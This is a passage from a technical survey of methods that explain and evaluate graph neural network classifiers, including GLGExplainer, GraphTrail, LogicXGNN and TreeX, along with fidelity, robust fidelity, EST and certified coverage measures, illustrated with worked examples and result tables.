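Steps 2 to 5 train together. For a fragment with vector e, the share assigned to prototype $p_i$ is

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j},\qquad r_i=\frac{\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2+1}{\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

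where ε is a tiny constant. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 0.01 and 4, the shares are about 99% and 1%. GLGExplainer then rounds, so the fragment counts entirely towards the nearest prototype. Without the rounding, the formulas matched the classifier less than half as often.

On Mutagenicity, two prototypes were enough. The fragments near $P_1$ contained nitro groups, and those near $P_0$ did not. The formula labels a molecule mutagenic if it has $P_1$, and non-mutagenic if it has $P_0$ but not $P_1$. The fitted network agreed with the classifier on 81% of test molecules. On BAMultiShapes, the agreement was 96% of test graphs.

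The BAMultiShapes formula differs from the true rule only in putting graphs with all three shapes into class 1. The classifier makes the same mistake on every such training graph. This is good evidence that GLGExplainer can describe what a classifier does, including its errors, and not just the labels in the data.

The evidence that each prototype stands for one recognisable structure is weaker. Azzolin and colleagues report a perfect purity of 1.00 on Mutagenicity, meaning all fragments in each cluster have the same label. But they gave every fragment without a known motif the label "Others", so a cluster of unrelated fragments can count as pure.

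### GraphTrail: from computation trees to a formula

*GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) works without another explanation method. It starts from computation trees, which record each node's neighbours layer by layer. A graph with n nodes has only n such trees, whereas the number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially.

1. List the tree of every node in every graph, and merge identical trees.
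2. Estimate a Shapley value for each tree. The players are the trees, and a set's value is the classifier's performance when pooling includes only the nodes whose trees are in the set.
3. Keep the k trees with the highest values.
4. Search for a short formula that combines these trees with AND, OR, NOT and XOR and matches the classifier's predictions. The search, called symbolic regression, repeatedly mutates and recombines the best formulas found so far.
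5. For display, replace each tree with the neighbourhood that most often produces it.

In the triangle with a tail from the background section, nodes 1 and 2 have the same two-layer tree, so the graph has three distinct trees. If the set contains only the tree of nodes 1 and 2, the pooled value is 10 + 10 = 20 instead of 38. The program can look up these values without passing messages again, so each Shapley estimate takes little compute.

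Armgaan and colleagues measure performance in step 2 against the true labels. A tree that causes many of the classifier's mistakes would therefore get a low value and probably drop out, although an explanation of the classifier ought to include it. The selection is still useful. On Mutagenicity, the formula agreed with the classifier on 72% of test molecules, compared with 55% when the trees were chosen at random.

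The formula can record whether a tree occurs but not how often, a limitation that Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge. They report that the formula includes six of the eight types of toxic group that chemists have identified in this dataset. Two of the six appear only as structures that could be extended into the known groups.

### What the reader sees

Both formulas refer to subgraphs only indirectly. In GLGExplainer, $P_1$ is true of a graph if the vector of one of its fragments is nearer to that prototype than to any other, and the reader sees the fragment closest to the prototype. In GraphTrail, a symbol is true if a certain tree occurs, and the reader sees one neighbourhood that produces it. Grounding links such a concept to actual subgraphs, and a formula can match the classifier perfectly even if the grounding is wrong.

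Suppose a classifier labels 100 molecules mutagenic, and each has a fragment in the same GLGExplainer cluster, P. The fragment is a nitro group in 60 of them and an amino group in the other 40. The rule "mutagenic if P" agrees with the classifier on all 100. If the program displays a nitro group for P, the reader sees the rule "mutagenic if it contains a nitro group", which agrees with the classifier on only 60.

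Computation trees are ambiguous in a different way, because a triangle and a six-node ring contain the same tree. A rule that requires this tree is true of both graphs, but a reader who is shown a triangle will wrongly exclude the ring, and one who is shown the five-node path around a node in the ring will wrongly exclude the triangle. Armgaan and colleagues call this a dilemma, because trees match the network's computation but are hard to read.

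They also measured how much GLGExplainer loses at this step. They replaced each prototype with its displayed subgraph and counted the concept as present only if the graph contained that subgraph. Fidelity here is the share of test graphs on which the formula agrees with the classifier.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, prototypes | GLGExplainer, displayed subgraphs | GraphTrail, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
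| BAMultiShapes | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| NCI1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The table shows that GraphTrail's trees beat GLGExplainer's prototypes, but it has no column for the subgraphs GraphTrail displays, so it doesn't show which method gives the reader a better rule.

The prototype scores are also far below the 96% and 81% that Azzolin and colleagues reported for GLGExplainer on BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity. Armgaan and colleagues attribute the difference on Mutagenicity to PGExplainer's code, which left out training molecules without nitro or amino groups and so biased the fragments towards those groups. They wrote to Azzolin and colleagues about this and received no answer.

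### A rival's test of GraphTrail

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the missing test in *LOGICXGNN*. Their introduction states that GraphTrail reached 66% fidelity on Mutagenicity in its concept space, but that none of its displayed subgraphs was chemically valid or matched any molecule in the dataset. In their tables, however, 62% of the subgraphs were valid, and fidelity was 74% with trees and 66% with displayed subgraphs, all averaged over three runs. The tables do report no valid subgraphs for BBBP, a dataset on whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain.

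The developers of a competing method ran these experiments. Armgaan and colleagues, who developed GraphTrail, do not appear to have published a reply. Their later method, GnnXemplar, explains node classifiers and is not a reply. Their response is available only through Geng and colleagues, who corresponded with them. By that account, Armgaan and colleagues agreed that impossible structures can occur, such as a hydrogen atom in a ring, and had redrawn subgraphs by hand for publication. They replied that fidelity is unaffected because they compute it on trees. That is true, but it also means that their fidelity scores cannot reveal errors in the subgraphs shown to readers.

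Part of the problem is a programming error. When GraphTrail's code draws a subgraph, it copies atom types from one list of nodes to another by position, although the two lists may be in different orders. A comment in the code marks this step as incorrect. Fixing the error would give each node the correct atom type but would not resolve the ambiguity between the triangle and the ring.

### How LogicXGNN builds its rules

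Geng and colleagues' method, LogicXGNN, stores real neighbourhoods from the start so that every concept has examples in the data:

1. For each node, compute a hash, which is a short code for the shape of the neighbourhood within L steps. Ignore the node features.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the classifier's output from the pooled vectors of whole graphs. Note which positions in the vector it uses and where it sets the thresholds.
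3. Compare each node's own vector with these thresholds, and record a 1 or 0 for each. The hash and these digits together form a predicate.
4. Record which predicates occur in each graph, and train a second decision tree to predict the class from them. Its branches are the rules.
5. Where several predicates share a shape, train a small tree on the node features to tell them apart. Its branches are the grounding rules.

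Geng and colleagues illustrate this with five small graphs. Each node has two features, its number of neighbours and its type (A or B). A one-layer network gives every node a vector of two numbers and classifies all five graphs correctly. The tree in step 2 needs only one of the two numbers, with a threshold of 0.18, and step 3 yields six predicates.

Predicates $p_1$ and $p_2$ both describe a node with a single neighbour, but with values on opposite sides of the threshold. The grounding tree finds that the node is of type A in $p_1$ and type B in $p_2$. Predicate $p_3$ describes a node with two neighbours, and no other predicate has that shape, so its grounding needs no features. The tree in step 4 uses only $p_3$, and the final explanation is:

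- class 1 if some node has degree 2, meaning two neighbours;
- class 0 if no node has degree 2.

Even this sentence is slightly broader than the predicate, because "degree 2" covers any node with two neighbours, while the hash also depends on whether those neighbours are connected to each other.

Other steps are approximate too. The thresholds in step 2 apply to averages over a whole graph, and step 3 reuses them for single nodes. If a graph has three nodes with values of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, their average is 0.13, which is below the threshold of 0.18 even though the first node is well above it.

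Like SymGraph's codes, LogicXGNN's hashes separate a triangle from a six-node ring even if all nodes have the same features. A standard network cannot do this, although Geng and colleagues state that the hashes distinguish exactly as much as such a network does. LogicXGNN can therefore produce a rule that separates graphs the classifier treats as identical, which is the opposite of GraphTrail's problem. The table of predicates in step 4 also includes only training graphs that the classifier labels correctly, so the rules cannot reflect its mistakes the way GLGExplainer's formula did on BAMultiShapes.

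On real molecules, the grounding rules are precise but hard to read. For example, one predicate from BBBP holds in either of two cases. In the first, a certain position has exactly one oxygen, and at least one of four marked bonds joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position has no oxygen, at least two of the marked bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

### Data-grounded fidelity

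To score the rules in the form a reader sees, Geng and colleagues define data-grounded fidelity:

$$Fid_D=\frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y(G)=y(G)]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

Here y(G) is the class that the classifier predicts for test graph G, and ŷ(G) is the class that the grounded rules give. The bracket is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. A graph that satisfies the rules of both classes, or of neither, counts as a disagreement. The weights w stop a large class from dominating the score. Suppose the classifier puts 80 molecules in one class and 20 in the other, and a rule puts all 100 in the larger class. The unweighted agreement is 80%, but weights that balance the classes lower it to 50%.

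The table gives each baseline's fidelity, first with its internal concepts and then with its displayed subgraphs. IMDB-BINARY is the dataset of film actors' networks. The last column gives running times in seconds for GLGExplainer, GraphTrail and LogicXGNN, in that order.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer: concepts / displayed | GraphTrail: concepts / displayed | LogicXGNN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
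| BAMultiShapes | 57.5% / 31.1% | 84.7% / 79.8% | 82.7% | 310 / 2,540 / 20 |
| BBBP | 52.5% / no rules | 97.2% / 50.0% | 85.3% | 360 / 5,650 / 140 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% / 39.0% | 73.9% / 65.9% | 81.4% | 730 / 20,050 / 610 |
| NCI1 | 58.1% / 9.6% | 68.7% / 60.0% | 73.8% | 880 / 24,070 / 440 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 53.5% / 0.0% | 66.7% / 35.4% | 74.2% | 330 / 1,070 / 20 |

GraphTrail loses 5 to 9 points on three datasets and far more on the other two. On BBBP, its displayed subgraphs match no molecule, so the rule puts every molecule in the same class and scores exactly 50%. The original IMDB-BINARY data has no node features, so swapped labels are unlikely to have caused the 31-point drop there. This suggests that fixing the programming error would not fully fix GraphTrail's grounding.

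LogicXGNN leads the better baseline by 21 points on average, with margins from 3 to 39. The comparison favours it in two ways. A baseline's concept counts as present only if the graph contains the displayed subgraph, whereas a LogicXGNN predicate also counts if the graph satisfies the grounding rule. This difference is reasonable if readers use the grounding rules, but the comparison doesn't show how well LogicXGNN's displayed subgraphs would do by themselves. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths.

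They describe LogicXGNN as 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. That roughly holds for GraphTrail, which took 33 to 127 times as long, but GLGExplainer took only 1.2 to 17 times as long. LogicXGNN also handled 203,088 Reddit discussions in a little over an hour with 87% fidelity, while both baselines exceeded the 12-hour limit.

A high score is informative only if the classifier has learned something. LogicXGNN reached 100% on BAMultiShapes for a graph attention network that classified 47.5% of the graphs correctly. Such a network probably gives nearly every graph the same label, so a rule that copies it is easy to write.

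Three further measures concern the quality of the subgraphs. Validity is the share of displayed subgraphs that occur as fragments of real molecules. Coverage is the share of a class that the rules still get right after Geng and colleagues discard the invalid subgraphs. (The next section turns to guarantees about how much of a class a motif covers.) Stability compares the subgraphs from three runs, each with a newly trained classifier. On Mutagenicity, the results were:

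| Measure | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Coverage of mutagenic molecules | 6% | 0% | 80% |
| Coverage of non-mutagenic molecules | 75% | 78% | 83% |
| Stability | 40% | 38% | 67% |

Rules built from valid subgraphs can still miss most of a class. All of GLGExplainer's subgraphs are real fragments, but they represent their clusters so poorly that the rules cover only 6% of the mutagenic class. On BBBP, LogicXGNN covers 98% of one class but only 48% of the other, and GraphTrail covers neither class.

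A grounded predicate can still be a poor unit of explanation for a chemist. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, which proposes the competing method TreeX, describes a LogicXGNN predicate that covers both nitro and amino groups because their shapes are similar. On BAMultiShapes, it also reports a clause for class 1 that requires a house-like pattern and excludes grid-like and wheel-like ones, although the dataset's definition puts such a graph in class 0.

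### Rebuilding the raw outputs from rules

The rules so far predict only which class the classifier will choose. TreeX also tries to reproduce its raw outputs, the numbers that the classifier converts into probabilities. It keeps the trained message-passing layers and final layers, and replaces the pooling step between them with a sum over rules, called a rule-to-graph readout:

1. Group the nodes of each graph by their final vectors, and mark the edges that many of the neighbourhoods in a group share. The marked edges form a subgraph.
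2. Group the results from all training graphs into shared concepts. To display a concept, take the most common size among its subgraphs, then the most common degrees, and then the subgraph closest to the group's centre.
3. For each class, learn rules that combine the presence and absence of concepts.
4. Give each rule a vector, built from the vectors of its concepts, and a learned weight. Add up the weighted vectors of the rules that hold, and run the classifier's final layers on the total.

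$$\hat o=\phi\Bigl(\sum_r w_r\,z_r\,e_r\Bigr)$$

Here $e_r$ is the vector of rule r, $w_r$ is its weight, and $z_r$ measures how fully the rule holds in the graph. φ stands for the classifier's final layers, and training adjusts the weights until $\hat o$ is close to the classifier's raw outputs. Suppose two rules hold fully, with one-number vectors of 4 and 1 and weights of 1.5 and −2. The total is 6 − 2 = 4, and without the first rule it is −2. Running φ on both totals shows how much that rule contributes to each class.

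The artificial dataset BA-Neg tests whether the rules can express the absence of a motif. One of its four classes consists of graphs with a house but no five-node cycle. TreeX learned the rule "concept 2 and not concept 7" for this class. The rule held for 98.8% of the training graphs in the class, and 97.2% of the training graphs that satisfied it belonged to the class.

TreeX's score is one minus the average gap between the rebuilt and original probabilities. For two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 give a score of 80%. The scores were 97% on BA-2Motifs, 92% on BA-Neg, 80% on BAMultiShapes, 79% on Mutagenicity and 76% on NCI1. On the last two datasets, which contain real molecules, the rebuilt probability is off by more than 20 percentage points on average, so a rule's contribution describes the reconstruction better than it describes the classifier.

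Removing negated concepts lowered the score on BA-Neg from 92% to 72%. However, TreeX represents a negated concept by reversing the signs of the original concept's vector. This is questionable because a molecule without a nitro group, for example, doesn't add a reversed nitro vector to the classifier's pooling step.

TreeX agreed with the predicted class for 89.0% of test graphs on BAMultiShapes, 80.4% on Mutagenicity and 74.2% on NCI1. The paper treats this agreement as equivalent to data-grounded fidelity and compares it with LogicXGNN's published 82.7%, 81.4% and 73.8%. The comparison is unreliable because TreeX explained a different type of network on different hardware. More importantly, TreeX counts a concept as present if a group of node vectors falls into the right cluster, whether or not the graph contains the displayed subgraph. Its agreement is therefore measured in concept space,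 like GraphTrail's 74% on Mutagenicity, and nobody has reported how much agreement would remain if the graphs had to contain the displayed subgraphs.

### Decoupling needs a link back

These methods show what decoupling costs as the vocabulary moves away from the input:

| Method | What makes a concept present | What stands for it in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GRAPHSHAP | The motif's edges | The same edges |
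| LogicXGNN | A neighbourhood's shape and thresholds on a node's vector | Common examples and a rule about features |
| GraphTrail | A computation tree | The neighbourhood that most often produces the tree |
| GLGExplainer | A fragment's vector near a prototype | The fragment closest to the prototype |
| TreeX | A group of node vectors near a cluster centre | A typical subgraph from the cluster |

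GRAPHSHAP can mislead in other ways, but the reader knows exactly which edges it changed. When a concept is a region in a vector space, the formula can be accurate even if the displayed subgraph doesn't match the concept. GraphTrail's 97% on BBBP is the clearest case, although a rival team measured it and faulty code contributed to it.

Anyone who publishes a class-level rule can measure the loss from grounding by scoring the rule twice on held-out graphs, once with the internal concepts and once with exactly what the reader will see. The loss is the difference between the two scores. On Mutagenicity, it was 8 points for GraphTrail and 23 for GLGExplainer.

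## Checking the explanation against the classifier

An explanation that is easy to read can still misdescribe the classifier. The least computationally demanding check queries the classifier three times per graph: on the original graph, on the graph without the explanation, and on the explanation alone. Further checks take more computation and catch errors that these queries miss.

### Removing the explanation or keeping only the explanation

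Let S be the part of graph G that an explanation selects, and let P(y | G) be the classifier's probability for the class y that it predicts for G. In these terms, the two fidelity measures from earlier sections are

$$\text{Fidelity}^+=P(y\mid G)-P(y\mid G\setminus S),\qquad \text{Fidelity}^-=P(y\mid G)-P(y\mid S)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, but 0.30 without the nitro group and 0.80 for the nitro group alone. Fidelity⁺ is 0.60 and Fidelity⁻ is 0.10. According to *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a high Fidelity⁺ means the explanation is necessary, and a low Fidelity⁻ means it is sufficient. The survey's combined score is the harmonic mean of Fidelity⁺ and 1 − Fidelity⁻, which is 0.72 here.

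Some studies record only whether the predicted class changes, which would give 1 and 0 for the same molecule. Others replace the predicted class with the true label, so the classifier's mistakes affect the score. Fidelity values are comparable only if they use the same version of the measure.

Both measures also favour large explanations. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, acknowledge that an explanation consisting of the whole graph gets the best possible scores. A fair comparison therefore requires explanations of equal size, or a plot of fidelity against size.

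### Why masked graphs mislead

A nitro group alone is a graph of three atoms, while an average molecule in the Mutagenicity dataset has about 30. The classifier was not trained on any graph like the isolated group, so its output may reflect the unusual size more than the nitro group itself. Removing a large explanation from a molecule causes the same problem for the remaining graph.

The two-layer network from the background section shows how badly this can distort the measures. It gives the triangle with a tail, which has four edges, a probability of 0.73. Deleting any one edge lowers the pooled value from 38 to 28 or less, and the probability falls to almost zero. Every explanation, including the tail alone, therefore has a Fidelity⁺ of 0.73, and every explanation that omits an edge also has a Fidelity⁻ of 0.73. The measures cannot rank these explanations because the network gives a low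 probability to every subgraph with fewer than four edges.

### Making smaller changes

Zheng and colleagues' repair, robust fidelity, deletes only a few edges at a time. Let $S_{\alpha_1}$ contain each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, and let $R_{\alpha_2}$ contain each of the other edges with probability $\alpha_2$. The measures become averages over random draws:

$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y\mid G)-P(y\mid G\setminus S_{\alpha_1})\bigr],\qquad \text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y\mid G)-P(y\mid S\cup R_{\alpha_2})\bigr]$$

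With $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$, these are the ordinary measures. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, so each draw deletes about a tenth of either the explanation or the rest of the graph. They averaged the results over 50 draws.

They tested the measures on explanations of known quality, which they made by deleting some edges from the planted or chemically expected motif and adding some irrelevant ones. They then computed the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edges by which the explanation differed from the motif. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fidelity⁺ and 1 for Fidelity⁻.

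| Classifier and dataset | Fidelity⁺: ordinary / robust | Fidelity⁻: ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 / −1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 |
| Graph convolutional network, MUTAG | −0.19 / −1.00 | −0.28 / 1.00 |
| Graph isomorphism network, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 / −1.00 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Graph isomorphism network, MUTAG | −1.00 / −1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 |

The improvement is large for the convolutional network on MUTAG, where the ordinary measures barely tracked the quality of the explanations. But the test assumes the classifier uses the expected motif. In one node-classification test, both the ordinary and the robust measures ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a network that generalised poorly.

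The robust score has another weakness when explanations are small. If an explanation consists of a nitro group's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, a deletion probability of 0.1 leaves both bonds in place in 81% of draws and deletes both in only 1%. For a classifier that needs both bonds, the expected score is 19% of the effect of deleting both. For a classifier that needs only one of them, it is 1%, and there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 draws deletes both. A low robust score can therefore mean that parts of the explanation can replace one another, so the ordinary score is worth reporting as well.

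Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, identify two more problems with robust fidelity. A classifier may be unreliable even after a slight change, and a tenth of a very large explanation can still be a lot to remove. Their remedy has two parts:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a share β of the input.
2. During the test, never remove more than that share. If a graph has 30 edges and β is 0.1, the limit is three edges, however large the explanation is.

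An older approach called ROAR removes the parts of each input that an explanation marks as important, then retrains the classifier on what remains. The pattern of removals can reveal the class to the new model. F-Fidelity avoids this leak because its random masks do not depend on any explanation, and it needs only one fine-tuned model for all explanation methods. In tests on images, time series and text, it recovered the known ranking of deliberately degraded explanations better than earlier measures. These tests did not include graphs, and the scores describe the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different features from the original classifier.

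### Explanations that only signal the label

Fidelity tests are also needed because a common training objective does not rule out empty explanations. The information bottleneck looks for an explanation G′ that determines the label Y but reveals little else about the graph G:

$$\min_{G'}\; I(G,G')+\alpha\,H(Y\mid G')$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and H is entropy, as in GNNExplainer's objective.

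An explanation that reveals only the label can be optimal. To prove this, assume that the graph determines its label, and let G\* be any optimal explanation. Construct G′ from the label alone, by drawing at random from the explanations that G\* gives to graphs with that label.

1. Within each class, G′ and G\* have the same distribution. They therefore leave the same uncertainty about the label, so H(Y | G′) = H(Y | G\*). They also have the same average size.
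2. G′ depends on the graph only through the label, so I(G, G′) = I(Y, G′) = I(Y, G\*).
3. The graph determines the label, so G\* reveals at least as much about the graph as about the label: I(Y, G\*) ≤ I(G, G\*).
4. It follows that I(G, G′) ≤ I(G, G\*). G′ is at least as good as the optimal explanation on both terms, so it is optimal too.

For example, suppose half of all molecules are mutagenic. One method returns a nitro group for every mutagenic molecule and a methyl group for every other molecule. Another returns a carbon atom for one class and a hydrogen atom for the other, like the self-explaining network in an earlier section. Both methods' explanations carry one bit of information about the label and one bit about the graph, so the objective gives them the same score.

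The proof has a gap, because the randomly drawn G′ may not occur in the graph it is supposed to explain. The example with carbon and hydrogen atoms does not have this problem, because every molecule in it contains both. Azzolin and colleagues prove a similar result for five designs of self-explaining network, using subgraphs that do occur in the graph. If every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each class, the network can reach the lowest possible loss by selecting the node that stands for the label.

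GNNExplainer and PGExplainer replace H(Y | G′) with a test of the classifier's own prediction for G′. A lone carbon atom is then a good explanation only if the original classifier labels it mutagenic. This prevents arbitrary signals, but the result depends on what the classifier predicts for a tiny fragment, which is again an off-distribution graph.

### Restoring parts of the graph

Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) can expose such signals. It keeps the explanation, restores random parts of the rest of the graph, and records the largest change d in the output:

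$$EST(S,G)=\max_{S\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G),f(G')\bigr)$$

In one dataset, every graph has red and blue nodes plus one green and one violet node, and the label depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. A self-explaining network can compare the two counts and then select the green or the violet node as its explanation to signal the answer. When only the green node is left, the network in this example selects green again, even though it has no red or blue nodes to compare. Its prediction does not change, so the explanation passes the keep-only test. EST can restore some blue nodes without the red ones, which makes the network switch to violet.

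Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of network to produce uninformative explanations of this type, then measured how many of the explanations each test rejected, using 50 alterations per graph. The ranges cover the results for all three kinds of network.

| Dataset | Fidelity⁺ | Fidelity⁻ | Robust Fidelity⁻ | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
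| MUTAG | 4–5% | 21–70% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 9–44% | 8–51% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

Robust fidelity fails on the coloured nodes because it deletes only edges, while the label depends on the nodes. EST did better than these three measures on every dataset, but on two datasets it still missed about half of the bad explanations.

Networks that nobody had manipulated also produced uninformative explanations. On MUTAG, two networks with accuracies of 81% and 78% often highlighted single atoms instead of functional groups, and EST rejected 65% and 75% of their explanations.

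A partly restored graph can also be off-distribution, so EST may reject a good explanation. EST also cannot detect irrelevant parts of an explanation. One network returned the whole graph as the explanation for every sentence, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

### Planted motifs as an answer key

Another common test compares the explanation with a motif that researchers planted in the data. This comparison is valid only if the classifier uses that motif. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* takes its title from this objection, and its code includes three test sets called infection, community and saturation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) likewise lists generating artificial data as one of three main sources of error in testing explanations.

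In BA-2Motifs, for example, the classifier could recognise a house graph by its triangle or its extra edge instead of the whole house. Suppose one explanation method reports exactly what the classifier uses, and another always points to the house:

| What the classifier uses | AUC of the accurate explanation | AUC of the explanation that always shows the house |
|---|---|---|
| The whole house | 1.00 | 1.00 |
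| Only the triangle | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Only the number of edges | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the classifier counts edges, an accurate explanation method gives every edge the same importance and therefore scores at chance. Before using planted motifs, a researcher should test the classifier on graphs where the motif and the edge count indicate different classes, such as a five-node cycle with an extra edge elsewhere in the graph.

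Reference rankings are also useful, and *GInX-Eval* (2023) includes three: random edge scores, the planted answer and the planted answer reversed. If removing the planted edges affects the classifier no more than removing random ones, the planted answer is a poor standard for that classifier.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses explanations to guide a network's training, and compares the planted answers with the output of eight explanation methods. This can show whether an explanation helps a network learn a task, which is different from whether it describes an existing classifier.

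### A benchmark without an answer key

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) delete edges in the order of importance an explanation assigns, then in random orders, and record how often the explanation's order lowers the classifier's output faster. They call this share pertinence and treat 0.5 as the level expected from a random order. Their benchmark covers eight explanation methods and about two million explanations.

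GNNExplainer's edge scores did little better than chance, with pertinence between 0.48 and 0.60 across four types of task. Integrated gradients scored between 0.84 and 1.00. Ties count as failures, so a score slightly below 0.5 does not mean an explanation is worse than random. Nerini and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer does worse because it has no access to the network's internals. This is doubtful, since GNNExplainer uses the classifier's gradients to adjust its mask.

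All the tasks concern nodes or single edges, so the results are only indirect evidence about graph classification. The selection rules also excluded SubgraphX and PGExplainer. Still, the comparison with random orders can be made without a planted motif, and a similar comparison is possible for motifs.

### Checks for motif explanations

The four checks below are proposed ways to test motif explanations. Related tests exist for edge scores and class-level rules, but the studies described above did not test these versions on motifs.

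**Random edges.** Compare the motif's effect with the effects of other edge sets from the same graph, with the same number of edges and the same connectivity. Nitrobenzene has 11 connected pairs of bonds, one of which is the nitro group's pair of nitrogen–oxygen bonds. The nitro classifier from an earlier section returns 0.9 if a nitrogen is bonded to two oxygens and 0.1 otherwise:

| Pair of bonds | Number of pairs | Fall in output when removed | Output when kept alone |
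|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Carbon–nitrogen–oxygen | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Carbon–carbon–nitrogen | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Carbon–carbon–carbon | 6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Removing the nitro group has no more effect than removing either of the two pairs that share a bond with it. Only the keep-only query distinguishes the nitro group from all ten alternatives. A random set would also rank first out of 11 about 9% of the time, so one small molecule is weak evidence and the comparison should cover many. Suitable alternatives may not exist for some graphs. For example, in a graph of two separate triangles, the only connected sets of three edges are the triangles themselves. Under the toggle rule, the random sets should also match the motif in how many edges they add and delete.

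GRAPHSHAP already queries the classifier with every motif masked. The whole motif vocabulary can be checked by comparing the resulting change in output with the change from masking an equal number of random edges. If the two changes are similar, the motifs explain very little of the prediction that random edges do not. A small total change is not conclusive, because a motif that raises the output by 0.3 can cancel one that lowers it by 0.3. The largest individual effects should therefore be reported alongside the total.

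One check is to repeat the explanation with a different list of motifs and compare the edges that the two explanations select. A disagreement, like the earlier one over nitrobenzene's carbon–nitrogen bond, can show that one list lacks something the classifier uses. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since both lists may lack the same structure.

An explanation can change with the random seed used to run the explanation method or to train the classifier. Running the method repeatedly on the same classifier, then on a retrained one, helps separate these causes. If the results differ for the same classifier, the explanation method is unstable. If they differ only after retraining, both explanations may be right, because two equally accurate classifiers can use different motifs. Nerini and colleagues repeated runs on the same classifier and found that six of the eight methods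 always returned identical scores. The exceptions were GNNExplainer and GraphMask, a method that learns which edges to erase. A method that always returns the same scores can still be wrong.

### Certificates for class-level motifs

A class-level method usually returns several motifs and the probability that the classifier gives each one. That probability can be high even for a graph unlike any real member of the class. *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Saha and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) proposes three measures based on the pooled vectors that the classifier computes. For each graph G that the classifier assigns to the class, let D(G) be the distance from G's vector to the nearest motif's vector.

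- Coverage is the share of these graphs with D(G) no greater than a radius r.
- Greedy gain area shows how quickly coverage builds up. Pick the motif that adds the most coverage, then the next best, and average the coverage after each pick.
- Overlap is the amount of repeated coverage. Add up the number of graphs that each motif covers, subtract the number covered by at least one motif, and divide by the latter.

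Suppose there are ten graphs and three motifs. Motif A covers graphs 1 to 6, B covers 5 to 8, and C covers 1 to 4. Together they cover eight graphs, so total coverage is 0.8. Greedy selection picks A, then B, then C, and coverage after each pick is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The greedy gain area is the mean of these values, 0.73. The overlap is (6 + 4 + 4 − 8)/8 = 0.75.

The guarantee concerns sufficiency risk, which is the average squared error in predicting a graph's class score from the motif assigned to it. Suppose the score changes by at most L times the distance between two vectors. Saha and Bandyopadhyay prove that

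$$\text{risk}\;\le\;L^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(G)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{D(G)\le r\}\bigr]+\tfrac14\bigl(1-\text{Cov}(r)\bigr)$$

The first term covers graphs near a motif, whose scores must be close to the motif's score. The second covers the remaining graphs, whose scores lie between 0 and 1 and so have a variance of at most ¼. Counting a graph at distance t in the first term instead of the second adds L²t² to the bound and removes ¼, so the bound is tightest at r = 1/(2L).

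Saha and Bandyopadhyay also give a coarser bound that depends only on coverage, by replacing every distance within the radius with r. At the recommended radius, L²r² = ¼, so the bound becomes

$$\tfrac14\,\text{Cov}+\tfrac14\,(1-\text{Cov})=\tfrac14$$

The resulting bound is ¼ whatever the coverage, and any score between 0 and 1 satisfies it. The angle-based version, which the paper uses in practice, has the same problem. Only the finer bound can be informative, but the paper reports coverage and no values for that bound.

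A set of motifs with higher coverage can still have a worse finer bound. With L = 1 and a radius of 0.5, a set that covers 90% of the graphs at a distance of 0.49 has a bound of 0.24, while a set that covers only 50% at a distance of 0.1 has a bound of 0.13.

With two classes, the standard is stricter still. The graphs assigned to a class all have scores between 0.5 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 1/16, or about 0.06. A bound above that is uninformative, so coverage must exceed 75% for the certificate to add anything.

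The angular version has another gap because its proof covers only scores computed from vectors rescaled to length 1, while a classifier's final layer normally uses the original lengths. Two vectors that point in the same direction have an angular distance of 0, but the classifier can give them very different scores if one is much longer.

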